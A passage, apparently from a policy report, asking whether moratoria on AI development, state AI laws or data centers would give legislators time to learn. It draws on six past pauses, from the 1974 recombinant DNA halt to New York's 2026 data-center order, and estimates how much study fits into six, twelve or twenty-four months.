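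The Belfer Center recommended both committee specialists and an office, along with better pay. If Congress has to choose, committee specialists would help sooner, but the office would probably keep its people longer, because committee staff jobs depend on which party is in control. A nonpartisan office can survive a change of majority, as the OTA did twice in the Senate, though it closed after the first such change in the House.

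## What earlier moratoria taught legislatures

Legislatures have used moratoria to gain time for study before, so the claim about AI can be checked against some past cases. Six pauses are documented well enough to judge. The earliest was a halt of about seven months that scientists imposed on themselves in 1974. The longest is a Swiss ban on growing genetically modified crops, which voters approved for five years in 2005 and now runs until the end of 2030.

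Six cases is a small sample, and it probably makes moratoria look better than they generally are, because all of these pauses came with some kind of study or review. None of them can show what lawmakers would have learned without a pause. They are better evidence of what goes wrong with study periods than of how often study periods succeed.

### Why an expiry date might help

The best theoretical argument for temporary laws comes from the law professor Jacob Gersen, whose 2007 article *Temporary Legislation* argues that they can be a sensible way to act under uncertainty. Legislators who pass a permanent law have to rely on what they know on the day of the vote. When a law expires after a few years, they decide again with more evidence.

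An expiry date also gives a law's supporters a reason to produce evidence that it works, because the law lapses unless they win another vote. A permanent law stays in force if legislators do nothing, and its opponents need a new majority in each chamber to repeal it.

This depends on evidence turning up in time and on legislators being willing to vote differently because of it. In simplified form, waiting is worthwhile if

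p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that useful evidence arrives before the expiry date, q is the chance that it then corrects a vote that would have been wrong, L is the loss from getting the permanent decision wrong, and C is the cost of the delay. If p is 50 percent and q is 20 percent, a wrong decision has to be at least ten times as costly as the delay. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will find that easy to believe. But if either p or q is close to zero, the learning argument fails however large the stakes are.

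The theory fits a temporary program better than a temporary ban. Legislators can watch a program operate and judge its results. A ban stops the activity they want to learn about, so the evidence has to come from trials, other places or activity that was already under way.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in the journal *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumors in animals. The request had no legal force and no end date. The signers wanted the pause to last until scientists understood the hazards better, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

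In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules that became stricter as an experiment's estimated risk rose. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines for the researchers it funded. This was very quick for a moratorium, but nearly everyone who learned from it was a scientist. No legislature had asked for the pause, and Congress did little during it. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months after Asilomar.

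Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the research in 1977. Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate it, while Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat in the House, wanted to leave it to the existing health department. They also disagreed over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, an argument Congress is still having about AI. Scientists lobbied hard against Kennedy's bill, and they had new evidence. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June had concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria in most laboratories was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy gave up on his bill that fall, and none of the others became law.

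Some members of Congress probably learned something in 1977, but the same people supplied both the new evidence and the lobbying, so the two are hard to separate. The evidence appeared after the pause was over, while research continued under the NIH rules. The Office of Technology Assessment didn't publish its broad study of genetic engineering until 1981.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got more out of a pause than Congress did. In July 1976 it asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months, and it later extended the request. It appointed a panel of residents, none of them researchers in the field, who spent the fall hearing scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions, and in February, seven months after the pause began, the council wrote that recommendation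 into an ordinance. The council only had to decide whether to permit certain laboratories in its own city, and the members who would vote had asked for the panel's advice themselves.

### The Internet tax moratorium

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 is the closest precedent for a federal bar on state AI laws, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas pointed to it as a model in 2025. For three years it barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on Internet access and discriminatory taxes on online sales. Congress let states that already taxed Internet access continue.

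Congress also created an Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce to study how governments should tax online business, and gave it 18 months to report. Its 19 members came from federal, state and local governments and from business and consumer groups. Disputes over who should sit on it delayed its first meeting until June 1999, eight months after the law passed. It still reported on time, in April 2000, with a year and a half of the moratorium left.

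But Congress had required a two-thirds vote for any formal recommendation, and the commission couldn't reach that on the main questions. A majority wanted a longer moratorium and a permanent ban on taxes on Internet access. Most of the state and local officials objected, because the states relied heavily on sales taxes and feared losing them as shopping moved online. The eighteen months of study clarified the disagreement but didn't reduce it much.

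The House voted for a five-year extension in May 2000, a month after the report, but the Senate didn't. The moratorium lapsed in October 2001, and five weeks later Congress renewed it for two years. It lapsed again in November 2003, for more than a year. Congress extended it in 2004, 2007, 2014 and 2015, then made the ban permanent in February 2016, more than 17 years after it began as a three-year pause.

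The 2004 extension came with a second study, by GAO, which reported in 2006 that the ban would have little effect on state revenues. It also found no statistically significant effect of taxes on whether households bought broadband, although concern about that effect was one of the main reasons for the ban. Legislators could read these findings as a sign that the moratorium was harmless or that it was ineffective. In 2007 Congress extended the moratorium for seven years, the longest term up to then.

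The hardest issue before the commission was whether states could make a seller in another state collect their sales tax. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that they could do so only if the seller was physically present there, but that Congress could change this rule. Congress never did, and the Court overturned its ruling in 2018. The states learned more than Congress in the meantime. In 2000 a group of them began simplifying their sales taxes to make it easier for online sellers to comply, and about two dozen eventually adopted a common agreement.

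### Switzerland's genetically modified crops

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Of the six pauses, this one was supported by the best research. Within a week, the government had asked the Swiss National Science Foundation to run a national research program (NRP 59) on the benefits and risks of GM plants. The program had 12 million francs, according to the foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*, and supported 30 projects.

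The moratorium also allowed research to continue. It doesn't apply to field trials or to imports of GM food and animal feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a summary by the government's expert committee on biosafety (SECB). Fabio Mascher, a scientist at a federal research station, planted GM crops in open fields to test their resistance to fungus and to see whether they spread. Legislators could therefore get evidence about the plants during the ban. A halt to training AI models might not let them get similar evidence about the models.

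But the research wasn't finished within the original five-year moratorium. It ran from 2007 to 2011, and the program published its conclusions in August 2012, nearly two years after the moratorium was due to end. Parliament had already extended the ban to November 2013. According to ECNH, the federal ethics committee on biotechnology, one reason was that the government wanted to wait for the results.

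The researchers found that the plants posed no particular danger to health or the environment. TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists* reports that they also found existing GM crops offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit, though this could change if plants had more useful properties. Greenpeace objected that the program had reviewed more than 1,000 studies by others on health effects but had done no health research of its own. Three weeks after the results came out, a French team published a study claiming that a type of GM maize poisoned rats. Other scientists criticized it at once, and the journal retracted it in 2013.

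The findings don't seem to have changed many votes. In February 2012, six months before the program reported, Markus Ritter, a farmer and member of parliament, had proposed extending the ban to 2017. TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians* reports that 121 of the 200 deputies backed him. The day after the results came out, even party leaders on the right told a newspaper they favored an extension.

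The research program had settled the question of safety reasonably well, but most deputies were no longer voting on that question, so it would be unfair to say that they simply ignored the science. If GM crops offered farmers almost nothing, keeping them out did little harm, and only a quarter of consumers said they were willing to eat them. An official of the farmers' union said that GM crops had to make ecological, agricultural and economic sense, and that they met none of these conditions.

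Switzerland's parliament has extended its moratorium on GM crops five times. The government had said in the Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* that the country would have to decide by 2013 how to keep GM and ordinary crops apart and protect consumers' freedom to choose. In 2021 deputies extended the ban again by 144 votes to 27 and asked for a report on much the same issue, according to *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021) by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops.

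The latest extension had more to do with slow drafting than with missing evidence. In 2022 parliament asked the government to draft a law on newer methods such as gene editing by mid-2024, AgroPages reports, but the government missed the deadline. A Senate committee first wanted to extend the moratorium by two years. In April 2025 the House voted 153 to 42 to extend it to the end of 2030, because the new law wouldn't be ready before the moratorium expired, according to Swissinfo. The Senate later agreed.

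### Biometric technology in New York schools

In December 2020, New York's legislature banned biometric technology, such as face and fingerprint recognition, in schools. The Lockport school district had installed 300 cameras that could scan people's faces (Foss, 2023, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). The ban was to last until at least July 2022, about 18 months. The state education commissioner could then lift it only after the state's Office of Information Technology Services had written a report. The law required the office's director to hold public hearings and to consult parents, teachers, and experts on school safety, privacy and civil rights (FindLaw, *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*).

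July 2022 was the earliest date the ban could end, not a deadline for the report, which the office finished 13 months later, in August 2023. Because the commissioner couldn't act without the report, the ban stayed in place. This meant the study could still inform the decision, but schools that wanted fingerprint readers for ordinary purposes, such as paying for lunch, also had to wait. The Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023), which represents the manufacturers' view, adds that the state's school boards association had objected to the ban from the start because it covered every kind of biometric technology.

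Commissioner Betty Rosa decided within two months. Her order, published by the New York State Education Department (2023), prohibits schools from buying or using facial recognition until a commissioner issues a new order. It lets each school decide on other biometric tools after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The order was more precise than the law it replaced, and its distinction between faces and fingerprints came from the study. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a report that changed a rule.

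However, the legislature had delegated the decision to the state official who used the report, and didn't have to vote again. Members could cite the report, and Assemblymember Monica Wallace praised it for finding that the risks of facial recognition "far outweigh any potential benefits", according to the New York State Assembly's *Assemblymember Wallace*. Foss describes a weaker finding, that the risks may outweigh the benefits. The caveat was lost, much as one had been when senators listened to Sam Altman on curing cancer. In 2024 two Democratic senators sponsored a bill to ban biometric technology in schools by statute, including the tools Rosa had just allowed. It reached the Senate's education committee that May and doesn't seem to have gone further.

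The ban also switched off Lockport's cameras, the state's best-known example of the technology in use. This was probably right, given the risk of misidentifying children. But the office then had no evidence from the New York district that had tried face recognition when judging whether it made schools safer.

### Cryptocurrency mining in New York

In November 2022 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for plants that burned fossil fuels to power the mining of Bitcoin and similar cryptocurrencies on site. Miners of these currencies run large numbers of computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles. This takes a great deal of electricity, and some companies had reopened old power plants to supply it. The state could renew existing permits only if the mining operation wouldn't use more electricity. Miners that bought their electricity from the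 grid could carry on.

The law told the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to prepare an environmental impact statement on mining across New York. Legislators let the moratorium expire in November 2024, and the department doesn't appear to have finished its final statement by then. Whatever legislators had learned about mining therefore doesn't seem to have come from the study they ordered.

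The pause stopped new permits for two years, and the state's climate law still gave the department grounds to refuse them afterward. Someone who mainly wanted to keep old power plants closed could reasonably call it a success. It failed as a study period, even though the legislature had chosen a narrow activity and assigned the study to a department that knew the subject. The legislature did not tie the end of the ban to the end of the study, so the department could finish late without consequences.

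### New York's data-center moratorium

New York officials seem to have learned from this when they designed the state's 2026 moratorium. On 14 July Hochul signed an executive order that pauses certain environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes an environmental impact statement, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The moratorium can't expire before its study is finished, as the mining moratorium did. Hochul has described the process as taking about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). If the department is as slow as the office that studied biometrics, developers could wait two and a half years.

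The order includes some shorter tasks with deadlines. The state had 60 days to publish guidance for towns negotiating with developers and to set up a working group on connecting data centers to the grid. The working group had to report within 90 days, and a review of the rules on water withdrawals is due within a year. These tasks are narrow and assigned to people who already know the subject, so they are more likely than the statewide statement to be finished on time.

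The legislature had passed its own version on 4 June, three days after Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it. King (2026) reports in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* that advocates had wanted a three-year ban and that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the last-minute bill a compromise. An earlier proposal would have continued the pause until the studies were complete and barred final rules for at least three years, according to DLA Piper (2026).

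The compromise shortened the pause much more than it shortened the study. New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar state environmental permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year after the ban takes effect. The Department of Environmental Conservation would have up to 18 months from the day the bill became law to issue its final report, including at least 120 days for public comment. The ban would therefore end before the report is due unless it starts at least six months after the bill becomes law. After the ban ends, developers would still face a hearing requirement and new electricity and water rates.

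The bill is better designed than the order for teaching legislators in one respect, because it requires the department to recommend new legislation, while the order sends the findings mainly to state agencies. But the bill also decides a good deal in advance, including separate electricity rates for data centers and labor standards for building them. Legislators could argue that nobody needs a study to know that households shouldn't pay for a data center's grid connection, but then they should probably have passed that part without a moratorium.

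Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported on 2 December that the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk. The law firm Hodgson Russ thinks a veto is likely. If the order's study takes a year, it will arrive in July 2027, just after the legislative session normally ends, and legislators would have to wait until January 2028 to act on it.

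### Whether data-center pauses work as study periods

New York is the largest example of a national trend toward restricting data centers. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict them, and many officials say they want time to study the issue. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

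Supporters of a data center moratorium in New York disagree about whether its purpose is to learn. NYPIRG, an advocacy group, thought it prudent "to pause to assess what's at stake". Eric Weltman of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigned for the three-year version, said "We know enough about data centers" to be certain that their unchecked growth was a major threat, according to the group's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). His position is coherent, but a study is unlikely to change the mind of someone who is already certain, and a moratorium needs votes from both kinds of supporter.

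Much of what a town needs to know is already available. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) collects 17 public guides from governments, researchers and advocacy groups. One, from the county that includes Cleveland, lists questions to ask developers and warning signs such as a vague application for a "technology park". Jackson and Bernard offer the guides as a foundation for a study period, but the guides could equally be an argument against a long one, since a planning board could read the most useful of them in a few weeks.

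The missing information is local, and companies hold most of it. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that figures on the water and energy use of individual facilities are often unavailable or inconsistent. Fengqi You, an engineering professor at Cornell University, calls data and transparency "the hardest part". New York could order the owners of its more than 130 operating data centers to report these figures without halting new ones, though a halt gives companies that want permits a reason to cooperate.

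Georgetown's brief suggests that governments could use transparency rules and consultation before resorting to a moratorium. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution make a similar point in the title of their article, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Ed Nadeau, who heads a New York pipe fitters' union, objected to losing a year of construction jobs but not to the rest of the legislature's bill, according to News From The States.

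The better argument for a halt is that building a data center is hard to undo. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests to connect data centers to New York's grid, with more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. If the state spent a year collecting data while issuing permits as usual, the information might come too late to change where those facilities were built. Jonathan Koomey, who researches energy efficiency, told Randolph that the main question is where to put data centers, and that question is much easier to answer before construction. The same argument applies to AI models only if releasing one is also hard to undo, which is true of models whose files anyone can download.

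New York's study will cover electricity, water, air pollution and noise. Legislators will learn almost nothing about AI models from it, or from the quarterly reports in Sanders's bill.

### The cases side by side

| Pause | Planned length | Who studied what | In time? | Did legislators use it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Open; about 7 months in practice | Scientists, on laboratory hazards | Yes | Hardly, during the pause | NIH guidelines; Congress passed no law |
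| Internet taxes, 1998 | 3 years | A 19-member commission, on taxing online business | Yes | Little; the commission was split | Repeated extensions, permanent in 2016 |
| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | 5 years | 30 research projects, on benefits and risks | No, nearly 2 years late | Little | Five extensions, now to the end of 2030 |
| Biometrics in New York schools, 2020 | At least 18 months | State technology office, on use in schools | No, 13 months after the earliest end date | An official did | Ban on facial recognition; schools decide on the rest |
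| Cryptocurrency mining in New York, 2022 | 2 years | Environment department, on mining's effects | Apparently not | No | The ban lapsed |
| New York data centers, 2026 | About 1 year, with no fixed end | Public service department, on environmental effects | Not due yet | Too early to tell | A rival bill awaits the governor |

All five government pauses had a named author, so that doesn't explain the differences among them. Money doesn't explain much either, because it improves the quality of a study but can't make anybody vote differently. Switzerland paid for the most thorough research and used it least, while Cambridge relied on a panel of residents and followed most of its advice.

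Setting a deadline for a report's author did help get the report done on time. The Internet tax commission had a deadline and met it despite a very slow start. The Swiss program followed an ordinary academic research schedule, and the office that studied biometrics had no deadline. The commission's report still didn't settle the tax question, so a deadline seems necessary but far from sufficient for a useful study.

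Cambridge's panel and New York's biometrics report had the most influence. Each dealt with a narrow question and went to someone who had to make a decision and hadn't already made it. This pattern appears in only two of seven cases, counting Cambridge, so it could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the evidence on briefings and deadlines. That evidence includes Colorado's long delay of its AI law, where legislators finally agreed when they were about to run out of time.

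In most of these cases, legislators learned less than the scientists and officials involved. Scientists and the NIH learned how to handle recombinant DNA, state tax officials learned how to make their systems work for online sellers, and New York's education department learned to treat fingerprints and faces differently. These officials worked on the subject for years, and many stayed in their jobs after the vote. Their knowledge may be enough to produce good rules, because an agency writes much of the detail anyway, but the record is poor if the aim is for lawmakers themselves to understand the technology.

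We can mostly only guess what would have happened without the pauses. The closest comparison is in Europe. According to scienceindustries, a trade association that wants looser rules, England passed a law on gene-edited crops in 2023 and the European Union has since adopted its own rules, while Switzerland was still working on a draft. But a slower law isn't necessarily a worse one. American towns could provide much better evidence. They have hundreds of local restrictions of different lengths, so researchers could compare the rules of towns that paused with those of similar towns that didn't.

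### How the theory holds up

Gersen's theory is reasonably accurate on one point, that a temporary law gives legislators another chance to look at an issue. Congress reconsidered Internet taxes every few years, and the Swiss parliament has debated GM crops far more often than it would have under a permanent ban. The expiry dates also prompted new studies, such as GAO's in 2006. Permanent laws are rarely reconsidered and studied in this way.

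The second look seldom changed the decision, though. In the formula, p was close to zero for cryptocurrency mining because the study wasn't ready. It was high for Internet taxes and the later Swiss votes, but q was low because legislators already knew how they wanted to vote. Voting again also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. Rebecca Kysar, a law professor who is much more skeptical than Gersen, argues that temporary tax laws let interest groups and politicians bargain over the same benefit repeatedly.

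Congress also missed a chance to learn from an actual lapse. When the Internet tax moratorium expired in November 2003, states were free to tax Internet access, and legislators could have watched what happened to prices and subscriptions. But a lapse is a useful test only if people believe the law might really end, and states had good reason to expect a renewal. Congress passed one in December 2004 and backdated the ban to cover the gap.

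What happens after a moratorium expires probably matters more than when it expires. In New York, the end of the mining ban returned power plants to the ordinary permit process, so legislators could let it lapse without much worry. In Switzerland, the end of the moratorium would have left gene-edited crops without the new rules that parliament wanted, so extending it was the cautious vote each time, regardless of the research findings. An AI development pause would put legislators in the same position as the Swiss parliament. If they hadn't agreed on permanent rules by the last month, letting the pause lapse would allow stronger models with no new rules in place, and extending it would be the easiest choice.

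## What fits into six, twelve and twenty-four months, and what lasts

A legislature can avoid that choice only by passing permanent rules before the pause ends, so it has less time to learn than the length of the pause suggests. A way of learning is quick enough if

S + P ≤ T − D

where S is the time it takes to set up, P is the time it then takes to produce something useful, T is the length of the pause and D is the time legislators need to draft and pass a law.

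D is the hardest of these to estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2012), a bill's path to becoming law is "rarely predictable". New York's legislature passed its data-center bill three days after its introduction, while Congress has worked on AI for years without passing a broad law. Four months is a reasonable estimate for legislators who already agree on what they want, but it is probably too short for Congress. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) describes a case in which the agency's experts advised committee staff on several AI bills for six months before markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

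The formula is a little too strict, because legislators can learn while they draft, and those six months of advice presumably taught the committee staff a lot. But they need some findings before they start drafting. For example, a committee can't sensibly write a licensing law for AI models until it knows whether any test can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

### Six months, a year and two years

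If drafting takes four months, a six-month pause leaves two months for learning, a one-year pause leaves eight and a two-year pause leaves 20. GAO can answer a technical question in as little as 24 hours and typically takes three months to produce a two-page Spotlight. It planned to finish full assessments within 12 months, according to a 2012 description published by EPTA.

The wait for a report can be much longer. GAO published its April 2025 assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects nearly two years after two senators requested it, according to Sen. Edward Markey's *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025). In 2024, while the senators were waiting, GAO published two other assessments of generative AI.

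The table gives all times in months. "Measured" means that somebody has done it in that time, in most cases only once.

| Method | Start-up (S) | Production (P) | Total | 6-month pause, 2 left | 12-month pause, 8 left | 24-month pause, 20 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one briefings on specific bills | 0, assumed | 2, measured | 2 | Just fits | Fits | Fits |
| A series of six hearings | 1, assumed | 2, assumed | 3 | Too slow | Fits | Fits |
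| Task force or forums | Partly counted in production | 8 (Senate) to 10 (House), measured | 8 to 10 | Too slow | Barely, at the Senate's pace | Fits |
| New fellows | 10 to 20, from program calendars | 2, measured | 12 to 22 | Too slow | Too slow | Only with lucky timing |
| Short report by an existing office | 0, assumed | 3, measured | 3 | Too slow | Fits | Fits |
| Full assessment by an existing office | Counted in production | 12, target, to about 23, measured | 12 to 23 | Too slow | Too slow | Fits at the target pace |
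| First report by a new office | About 15, measured (OTA) | About 6, measured (OTA) | 21 | Too slow | Too slow | A month late |

In six months, a legislature can do little more than hold briefings and question experts it already employs. Local governments can do more in that time. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends at least 180 days for a local data-center moratorium, so that officials can notify residents and involve them in the decision. Coweta County, Georgia, chose 180 days, and Prince George's County, Maryland, chose six months. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500. A town council deciding where to allow a type of building can learn much of what it needs from residents and published guides, but a legislature deciding how to license AI models probably can't.

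Of the three lengths, only two years leaves room for a full assessment, and one that took as long as the assessment the senators waited for would still arrive too late to inform the drafting. A new office that took as long as the OTA to get started would also be too late, though Spain's Oficina C published its first reports the year after it was founded. Fellows could help in time only if Congress enacted the pause shortly before an application deadline.

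These results depend heavily on D, the drafting time. If drafting took eight months, a year's pause would leave time for briefings, hearings and short reports but not for a task force. Agreeing in advance on which committee will write the bill and when to vote might gain a legislature as much time as extending the pause.

### A one-year pause with and without an assessment office

Suppose a legislature halts the release of stronger AI models for twelve months and reserves the last four months for drafting. It wants to decide whether to require companies to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

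In a legislature with an office like GAO's technology team, a committee's chair and senior minority member could agree on the question in the first month. Within days, the office could tell them which parts of it earlier reports had already answered. It would spend months two to four on a short report about what current tests can and can't detect. The committee could use months five to eight to hold a hearing where AI companies and independent testers respond to the report, and to brief, one on one, the members likely to decide the vote. From month nine, the office's experts could check each draft of the bill, sometimes overnight. A full assessment started on the first day would not arrive until month twelve, even on schedule, so drafters would have to rely on its interim findings.

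A legislature without an office would have to find its experts first, which could easily take all eight months. The commission on Internet taxes held its first meeting eight months after Congress created it. A contract with the National Academies takes six to nine months to arrange before the study starts. The best model for such a legislature is probably Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a panel of residents took about six months to make a recommendation on recombinant DNA. A panel that fast would report in month six and leave two months for hearings.

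So a legislature without an office could still get a good answer to one narrow question, and it could read GAO's published reports for free. The lack of an office would matter more in months nine to twelve, after the panel has finished its work. If a lobbyist then suggests replacing "likely" with "imminent" in the definition of a dangerous model, the drafters may have nobody neutral to ask what that change would do.

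That help has become more valuable since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts in Loper Bright to stop deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Noveck argues that the ruling moved responsibility for some of the most complex areas of the economy from agency specialists to overstretched congressional offices. If Congress writes a vague definition of AI, it can no longer count on courts to accept an agency's reading of it.

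### Whether a pause frees any time

All of this assumes that legislators would spend those months on AI. A moratorium restricts companies or states, but legislators would still have their other work.

The best figures on how members of Congress divide their time are old and come from a small survey. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Life in Congress* (2013), 25 House members reported working about 70 hours a week while the House was in session. They said they spent 35 percent of their time on legislation and policy when in Washington, and 12 percent when in their districts. That is about 25 hours a week in Washington for all the subjects Congress deals with. A member who gave AI one-twentieth of that time for 30 weeks a year would spend about 37 hours on it. Even this may be too high, because members have a reason to tell researchers that they spend more time on policy than on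 campaigning.

At that rate, a member who wanted to double their time on AI during a one-year pause would need another 37 hours. That is possible, and Don Beyer has found far more for his degree. But the hours would have to come from other work, such as farm bills or meetings with visitors from home, and the pause would give the member no new reason to do less of that work.

Staff have the same problem. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* cites a survey of 184 senior congressional aides in which only 6 percent were very satisfied that members had time to understand and deliberate on policy. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* reports that 81 percent of 138 senior aides surveyed in 2023 said they felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs.

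The 2023 survey also found that the share of aides who were very satisfied with Congress's access to good nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch was 20 points higher than in 2022. The foundation thinks a House committee on modernizing Congress was probably behind the improvement. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of aides, and satisfaction doesn't show how much aides know, but if the improvement was real, it happened without a moratorium.

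A pause could even add to legislators' work, because people affected by it ask for exemptions. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed her state's data-center moratorium but said she would have signed it if it had exempted one project that already had approval, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Legislators who spend the first months of a pause arguing over exemptions will learn much more about particular companies than about AI.

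### What deadlines do to attention

A moratorium's expiry date is the part most likely to change how legislators spend their time. In *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points*, Adler and Wilkerson (2013) quote a Senate committee aide as saying, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation."

Political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson studied several decades of lawmaking and found that a program's expiry best predicted when Congress would make a big policy change, according to *Congress works better than many think, new research shows* (2012). Most major programs expire every four to six years. Members and lobbyists know the schedule years ahead, so they save their proposals for the year when Congress will act. Adler and Wilkerson add that Congress has had less success changing immigration and energy policy, which have no such schedule.

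Their finding supports putting an end date on an AI moratorium, but it doesn't show that a date makes Congress act. Congress may put expiry dates on programs it already expects to revise. Immigration is also one of the most divisive subjects in American politics, so a schedule might not have helped much there. Wilkerson himself says that Congress sometimes renews an expiring law because the parties can't agree on anything better.

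An AI moratorium also differs from a program like highway funding, where nearly everyone involved wants Congress to pass something before the program lapses. If a pause on AI development were about to lapse, deadlock would give the companies what they want. If a moratorium on state AI laws were about to lapse, the companies would want a renewal, which can be one line in a larger bill. A deadline is most useful if both sides dislike what happens when it passes. Legislators could arrange that by writing modest rules that take effect automatically if they fail to agree on anything else.

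Deadlines also compete with one another. Sarah Binder, an expert on Congress, told Morning Consult's *Congress on Deadline* (2015) that several deadlines and little floor time "force majorities to prioritize". Adler and Wilkerson (2014), in *Congress and the President Set Your Sights Low*, complained that only the most visible expiring laws, such as the farm bill, still got Congress moving, while the rest lingered. An AI moratorium would surely be visible enough in its last weeks. But in its first months it would probably lose out to everything with a nearer deadline, and some members would feel they had already dealt with AI by voting for the pause. Legislators might then turn to AI only when the drafting period begins, when a finished study would be useful but it is too late to commission one. An assessment for a one-year pause should therefore arrive around month eight, and the law should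 require a hearing on it within weeks.

Congress already has other deadlines it could use. Good Authority's *More from Scott Adler and John Wilkerson* cites a 2012 act that extended a payroll tax cut. The extension took up less than one of the act's 102 pages, and other parts changed unemployment benefits and Medicare payments and authorized auctions of radio spectrum. Members could also attach AI rules to the annual defense bill, as House leaders tried to do with the state-law moratorium.

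Legislators could also put the expiry date on the rules. The law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker (2023) want Congress to go back to renewing regulatory laws regularly, with sunset clauses where members need prompting. They worry that agencies use old, broad powers for purposes that the original Congress never anticipated, which seems especially likely with AI. They accept that mandatory renewal will sometimes do more harm than good.

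An AI law that expired after three years would create the same deadline as a three-year moratorium, and by then legislators would have seen the effects of its rules. But companies might delay expensive changes in the hope that the law would lapse. Anyone who thinks the next generation of models could be catastrophic will not want to learn from a law that allows companies to release them.

### How fast knowledge about AI dates

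*Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* (Adler and Wilkerson, 2013) quotes a 1789 speech in which Representative Thomas Tudor Tucker argued that a perpetual law could be justified only if its subject and circumstances never changed. Few subjects meet that test, and AI is further from meeting it than most.

During a moratorium on state AI laws, AI keeps advancing at full speed while legislators study it. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, which would mean 3.3-fold growth in a year. For models since about 2024, it has also estimated a faster doubling time, closer to four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

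The age of the evidence on the day of the vote matters more to a legislature than the report's publication date. Suppose staff collect their data on AI capabilities in month two of a one-year state-law moratorium and members vote in month twelve. By then the best models will handle tasks 2.7 times as long as the report describes, or 5.7 times as long at the faster pace. If staff update the data in month eight, just before drafting starts, the tasks will be only 1.5 times as long as the report describes, or twice as long at the faster pace. Any study of AI should include an update like this, which takes little work.

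Growth this fast also quickly makes legal thresholds outdated. Suppose a legislature learns how long a task today's best models can complete and decides to regulate only models that can handle tasks ten times as long. Companies would reach that threshold in 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. If a report gives legislators a capability level without a growth rate, they could write a rule for exceptional models that soon covers ordinary ones.

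Task length is only a rough guide to how quickly a report goes out of date. METR mostly measures software work, and what a legislator needs to know about water use or liability changes more slowly. Rules can also change during a study. GAO (2025) notes that the executive branch significantly revised its AI guidance in early 2025, while GAO was studying how federal agencies used generative AI. None of the three kinds of AI moratorium would stop a president from making such changes.

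A data-center moratorium might slow the technology. If it halved the pace, so that a doubling took 14 months, the tasks AI models can complete would still become 1.8 times as long in a year. A short moratorium would probably slow progress less than that, because companies could improve their methods and use existing facilities. New York's order pauses certain permits in one state, so it will barely affect what AI models can do by the time the state's study is finished.

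AI would change much more slowly during a development pause. Companies could still build better software around existing models, and users would still find new uses for them, but test results from month two should still be roughly accurate in month twelve. Researchers could also test existing models more thoroughly than they can when a new one appears every few weeks.

But the pause would also stop new evidence on the most divisive question, whether AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Legislators would keep learning about models that companies planned to replace. If chips and research ideas accumulated in the meantime, the first models after the pause could be far more capable, and knowledge that had stayed accurate for a year might be out of date within a few months. Nobody knows how much more capable those models would be, since that depends on how much research the pause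 allowed.

Will quotes the announcement of the bill for a permanent technology office, in which Daniel Correa, head of the Federation of American Scientists, argued that AI is changing the assumptions behind policy faster than policymakers can build their own expertise. A supporter of a pause could make the same argument, though a pause would slow the change in AI rather than speed up the growth of expertise, as an office would.

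### Delay compared with permanent capacity

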